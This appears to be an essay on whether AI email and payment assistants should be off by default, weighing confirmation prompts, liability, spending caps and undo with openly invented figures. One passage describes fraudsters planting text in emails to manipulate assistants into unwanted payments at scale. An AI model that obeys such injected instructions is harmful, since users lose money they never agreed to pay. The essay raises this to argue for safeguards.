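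Horvitz's framework treats a question as a way to find out what the user wants, but people often approve prompts without reading them. A test for confirmation prompts should allow for this. Let *u* be the probability that an action is unwanted, *h* the harm it would do, *r* the share of unwanted actions that users approve anyway, and *c* the cost of answering. Asking is worthwhile when

*u*(1 − *r*)*h* > *c*

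Suppose 2 per cent of actions are unwanted, users let through 40 per cent of those, and answering takes five cents' worth of time. These numbers are also invented, but 40 per cent is close to what Yan found when people decided on each action.

| Unwanted action | Harm | Average harm prevented per prompt | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled email | $0.50 | $0.006 | $0.05 |
| Wrong payment | $200 | $2.40 | $0.05 |

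A prompt for payments easily passes the test, but a prompt for filing does not. The break-even point is a harm of about $4.20. The test does not count wanted actions that users refuse by mistake. It also holds *r* fixed, although needless prompts about filing may make users less attentive to prompts about payments.

As assistants become more reliable, prompts become harder to justify. If only one payment in a thousand is unwanted, and users approve 86 per cent of those, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, each prompt prevents less than three cents of harm on average but still costs five cents. Each wrong payment would still cost $200, so the vendor would need a safeguard that doesn't rely on the user's attention.

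Prompts can also change which default is best. Suppose all of the $40 harm in the first calculation came from payments, and prompts prevented 60 per cent of it. Ignoring the time users spend answering prompts, default-on would cost $4.35 per user instead of $10.83. That is less than default-off but more than active choice.

### The case for opt-in

Harm is greatest when nobody can reverse the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for all irreversible actions, such as sending emails and making purchases, but generally not for reversible ones such as searching the web. This rule might interrupt people less than expected. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents its customers had built, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly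 half were in software engineering. The irreversible share would be much higher for an assistant whose job includes sending email.

A rule of this kind needs a way to identify high-impact actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a policy should list them by tool, instead of leaving the model to infer them from the wording of a request. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, object that broad categories cause needless interruptions, because a rule about changing files treats a scratch file like a user's home folder. They trained a model to decide whether each action should go ahead, need approval or be refused. The best general-purpose models they tested made the right decision in only about 70 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, but an error rate anywhere near 30 per cent is too high for payments. A vendor could use a fixed rule for payments and let a model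 assess actions that are easier to reverse.

The first calculation left out harm to people other than the user. Suppose the assistant causes $2 of harm to the people it writes to for each user who has it on. In the $2 column of the first table, default-on would cost $2.51 per user and active choice $2.40, so default-on would no longer be the best option. Opt-in reduces this harm only by reducing the number of users. Whether the sender opted in makes no difference to a colleague who receives someone else's salary details, so harm to others is also a reason to limit what the assistant may do once it is on.

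The planner in Carroll and colleagues' model cares only about employees, whereas a vendor also cares about how many people use its product. In the invented example, 97 per cent of users have the assistant turned on under default-on and 7 per cent under default-off. If the vendor earns $3 from each active user, default-on brings in an extra $2.70 per user on average. The vendor therefore has the same reason to choose default-on whether the harm to unwilling users is $2 or $40.

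An email assistant also reads text written by strangers, some of whom may be trying to manipulate it. The British security think tank RUSI points out in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026) that fraudsters no longer need to fool a person if they can fool the person's AI. A trick that works on one copy of an assistant may work on all of them, so assistants could make thousands of unwanted payments at once. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns that such a payment may still count as authorised, even though the user made no judgement about it, and that existing rules on scam refunds fit poorly when the fraudster deceives software rather than a person.

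Requiring opt-in reduces the number of targets, and users who opt in at least know their assistant can make payments, though the assistant is no harder to fool.

### The case against opt-in

Opt-in imposes a cost even when the assistant is safe. Default-off costs $6.37 per user in both columns of the first table, because people who would have liked the assistant never turn it on. Vendors can reduce this loss by making it easier to opt in. Carroll and colleagues describe a scheme in which employees could join a pension plan by signing a card with the contribution and investment already filled in. It raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points compared with ordinary opt-in. An email program could offer a similar shortcut for turning on filing and drafting, though the risk is that a vendor would include permission to make payments in the same shortcut.

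A rule that requires too many approvals may protect nobody. Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate specific forms of supervision, and that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. In its data from before automatic review became the default, newer users of Claude Code allowed all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

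Monitoring suits programming, because users can test code before releasing it and stop the agent partway through. It helps little once an email has been sent. In preliminary interviews by Zhou and colleagues, seven of eight people disliked checking an agent's work only at the end, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". These are good reasons not to require constant prompts, but much weaker reasons not to ask once whether an assistant may make payments at all.

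Opt-in may also favour people with more time, money or technical confidence. *The Unusual Suspects*, a study of why people neglect website updates, reports that more than half of website-building software installations lack the latest security patches, and that warning their owners often has little effect. The German research institute CISPA quotes one of the researchers as saying that many owners cannot afford to hire an agency to do the updates. An opt-in assistant could likewise fail to reach people who often forget bills and would benefit most from it. But if a harmful assistant is on by default, those same people may be the least likely to work out how to turn it off. Unequal take-up is therefore an argument against opt-in only for features that do more good than harm.

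Requiring opt-in may burden small firms more than large ones. Suppose it costs $50,000 to design and test a choice screen and keep records of the answers. A firm with a million users would spend five cents per user, while a firm with 10,000 would spend $5. A well-known company may also find it easier to persuade people to opt in. A standard screen supplied by the phone or computer would lower the cost, but it would give more power to the companies that make those devices. There is little direct evidence on how large these burdens would be.

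### Default-on actions that help

Automatic emergency braking shows that software can do a lot of good by acting without asking. It applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent, and drivers normally do not have to turn it on. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by carmakers and the US government, combined data on 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with the system had 49 per cent fewer crashes in which they struck the vehicle in front, and 55 per cent fewer such crashes with moderate or worse injuries. A related system reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9 per cent.

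In one study, lane-departure warnings alone had no significant effect on run-off-road crashes, but cars that could also steer themselves back into their lane had about 5 per cent fewer. The study recorded which systems each car had, but not whether drivers left them on. It therefore measured the benefit of fitting the systems, but not how much of that benefit would be lost if drivers had to opt in.

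Automatic security updates are closer to the email assistant, and the evidence for them is less clear. WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, has installed minor security updates automatically since 2013, according to PortSwigger. A study described by Naked Security had found that about 73 per cent of the most popular WordPress sites ran versions with known security flaws. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017) later found that less than 35 per cent of website-building programs were out of date, a much better record than that of the server software they ran on, and attributed this partly to automatic updates. The two studies used different samples and measures, so comparing them does not show how much automatic updates helped.

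Users may get some of the benefit without letting software act alone. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that software projects that automatically generated proposed security updates fixed vulnerable components 1.4 times faster than others. A developer still had to accept each proposal. Projects that use such tools may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

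Automatic updates can themselves spread malicious software. Wordfence's *Hacking 27% of the Web via WordPress Auto-Update* (2016) described a flaw that might have let an attacker use the default-on update system to send such software to as much as 27 per cent of the web at once. In June 2026 WordPress.org announced that it would delay distributing new releases of plugins, which are add-ons to WordPress. Patchstack, a security company, measured a typical delay of about 24 hours in early July and under seven hours from 16 July. A delay gives people a chance to catch a malicious release without requiring millions of site owners to approve updates.

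Spam filtering is the most familiar default-on action in email. Asking users about each message would defeat its purpose, since they would have to look at the spam to answer. A filter can hide an important message, but the user can usually recover it from the spam folder.

Almost everyone wants fewer crashes, security flaws and junk messages. If 98 per cent of users wanted the assistant in the first calculation, default-on would cost only $0.72 per user even with a harm of $40, which is less than the cost of asking everyone. Fewer people are likely to want software that pays invoices.

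An opt-in rule should therefore still allow automatic security fixes, even though new agents often arrive in updates too. WordPress has long handled security fixes differently from other updates. Wordfence's *WordPress Auto-Updates* (2020) explains that minor security updates were automatic at the time, but site owners had to install major versions themselves, and automatic plugin updates were off by default. A vendor that bundles an unwanted assistant with a security fix gives people a reason to skip the update.

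### Alternatives to an opt-in rule

Making vendors pay for losses would give them a reason to choose safer defaults. In the $40 example, default-on would expose the vendor to average claims of $10.80 per user, more than the $2.70 it gains in revenue. But if only one harmed user in ten claimed, the vendor would pay $1.08 per user and still profit from default-on.

Contactless cards in the UK combine liability with spending caps. Banks and payment firms must refund customers when someone else uses a lost or stolen card. Since March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, has let firms with strong fraud controls set their own contactless limits. Vixio's *UK Poised To Scrap Fixed Contactless Card Limits* reports that the FCA based this partly on the expectation that firms would keep fraud low because they had to pay for it. The FCA's *Proposed contactless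 changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) puts contactless fraud at about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. Liability alone cannot explain the lower rate, since firms must refund the other kinds of unauthorised fraud too.

Liability is harder to apply to agents because someone has to establish what the user wanted. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The user has not specifically authorised any payment, so it is unclear which payments count as unauthorised.

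Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), suggests that regulators might adapt for AI assistants the UK's rule for people tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The victim's payment firm refunds most losses up to £85,000, and the recipient's firm bears half the cost. Users would get their money back without suing a software company. But neither payment firm designed the assistant, so its vendor would have little reason to improve it unless the firms could pass on some of the cost. A refund also cannot restore a deleted archive or recall a private message that the assistant has sent.

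Spending caps limit a loss even if the user never reads a prompt. The old contactless rules allowed up to £100 per payment without further checks, and required a check after either £300 in total or five payments in a row, according to Linklaters. A thief could therefore take at most £300 or £500, depending on which running limit the bank used. Hogan Lovells reports that most respondents to the FCA wanted to keep the existing limits, mainly because of fraud and its effect on vulnerable customers. The FCA expected most firms to keep them for now, and encouraged firms to let customers set their own limits (FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*).

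A payment assistant could have the same two kinds of cap, one on each payment and one on the running total. Even with caps, contactless fraud came to £41.5 million in 2023, according to the FCA. Spending caps also do not apply to messages, but a vendor could limit how many new people an assistant writes to in a day.

A rule requiring undo would reduce the harm from actions that users notice in time. If it let them recover 90 per cent of a wrong $200 payment, the remaining harm would be $20, and a prompt costing five cents would still prevent an average of 24 cents of that harm. The case for asking users about payments therefore remains even with undo. For actions that software cannot reverse, the nearest substitute for undo is a delay like the one WordPress.org uses.

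A vendor could also turn on only the reversible actions by default. Suppose filing and drafting account for $7 of the assistant's $10 benefit and $2 of its $40 harm, and sending and paying account for the rest. Each group has its own switch, and 70 per cent of users want each. Turning on filing and drafting costs $0.57 per user, and leaving sending and paying off costs $1.96. The total of $2.53 is far below the cost of turning everything on or off by default. A perfect active choice would cost only $1, but an active choice would cost more than $2.53 if more than about 8 per cent of people answered wrongly.

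The FCA has drawn a similar line for financial services. It published its guidance on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, on 24 November 2026. According to Albu (2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*), the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. It also wants agents to have clear limits, according to O’Hanlon (2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

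### What each side would need to show

Supporters of an opt-in rule would need to measure the harm to people who never chose the feature. Stories of bad payments are not enough, since some of those would also happen to users who opted in. With the invented numbers used here, unwilling users would have to lose more than $23.50 each to justify default-off over default-on, but only $3.60 to justify asking everyone. Supporters would also need to show that vendors could not undermine the rule. One useful check would be whether most people who had opted in to payments knew they had done so.

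Opponents of an opt-in requirement would need to show that most people who leave the feature on would have chosen it. A low opt-out rate cannot show this. They would also need to show that unwanted actions are rare or that users can recover from them. If a wrong payment costs $200 and users catch 60 per cent of them, the prompt test suggests that asking is worthwhile unless fewer than one payment in 2,400 is unwanted. A vendor would have to check about 7,200 payments and find no unwanted ones to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that standard. The sample should include fraudulent invoices, because an assistant that performs well on honest mail may still fail when someone tries to deceive it.

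If users catch only 14 per cent of wrong payments, the standard falls to about one in 560, because the prompt protects them so little. A vendor that wants to drop the prompt on those grounds should have to show that a cap, a delay or a guaranteed refund would protect users better. Only vendors have records of what their assistants did and which actions users reversed or disputed, so it is reasonable to keep payments opt-in until a vendor publishes those figures.
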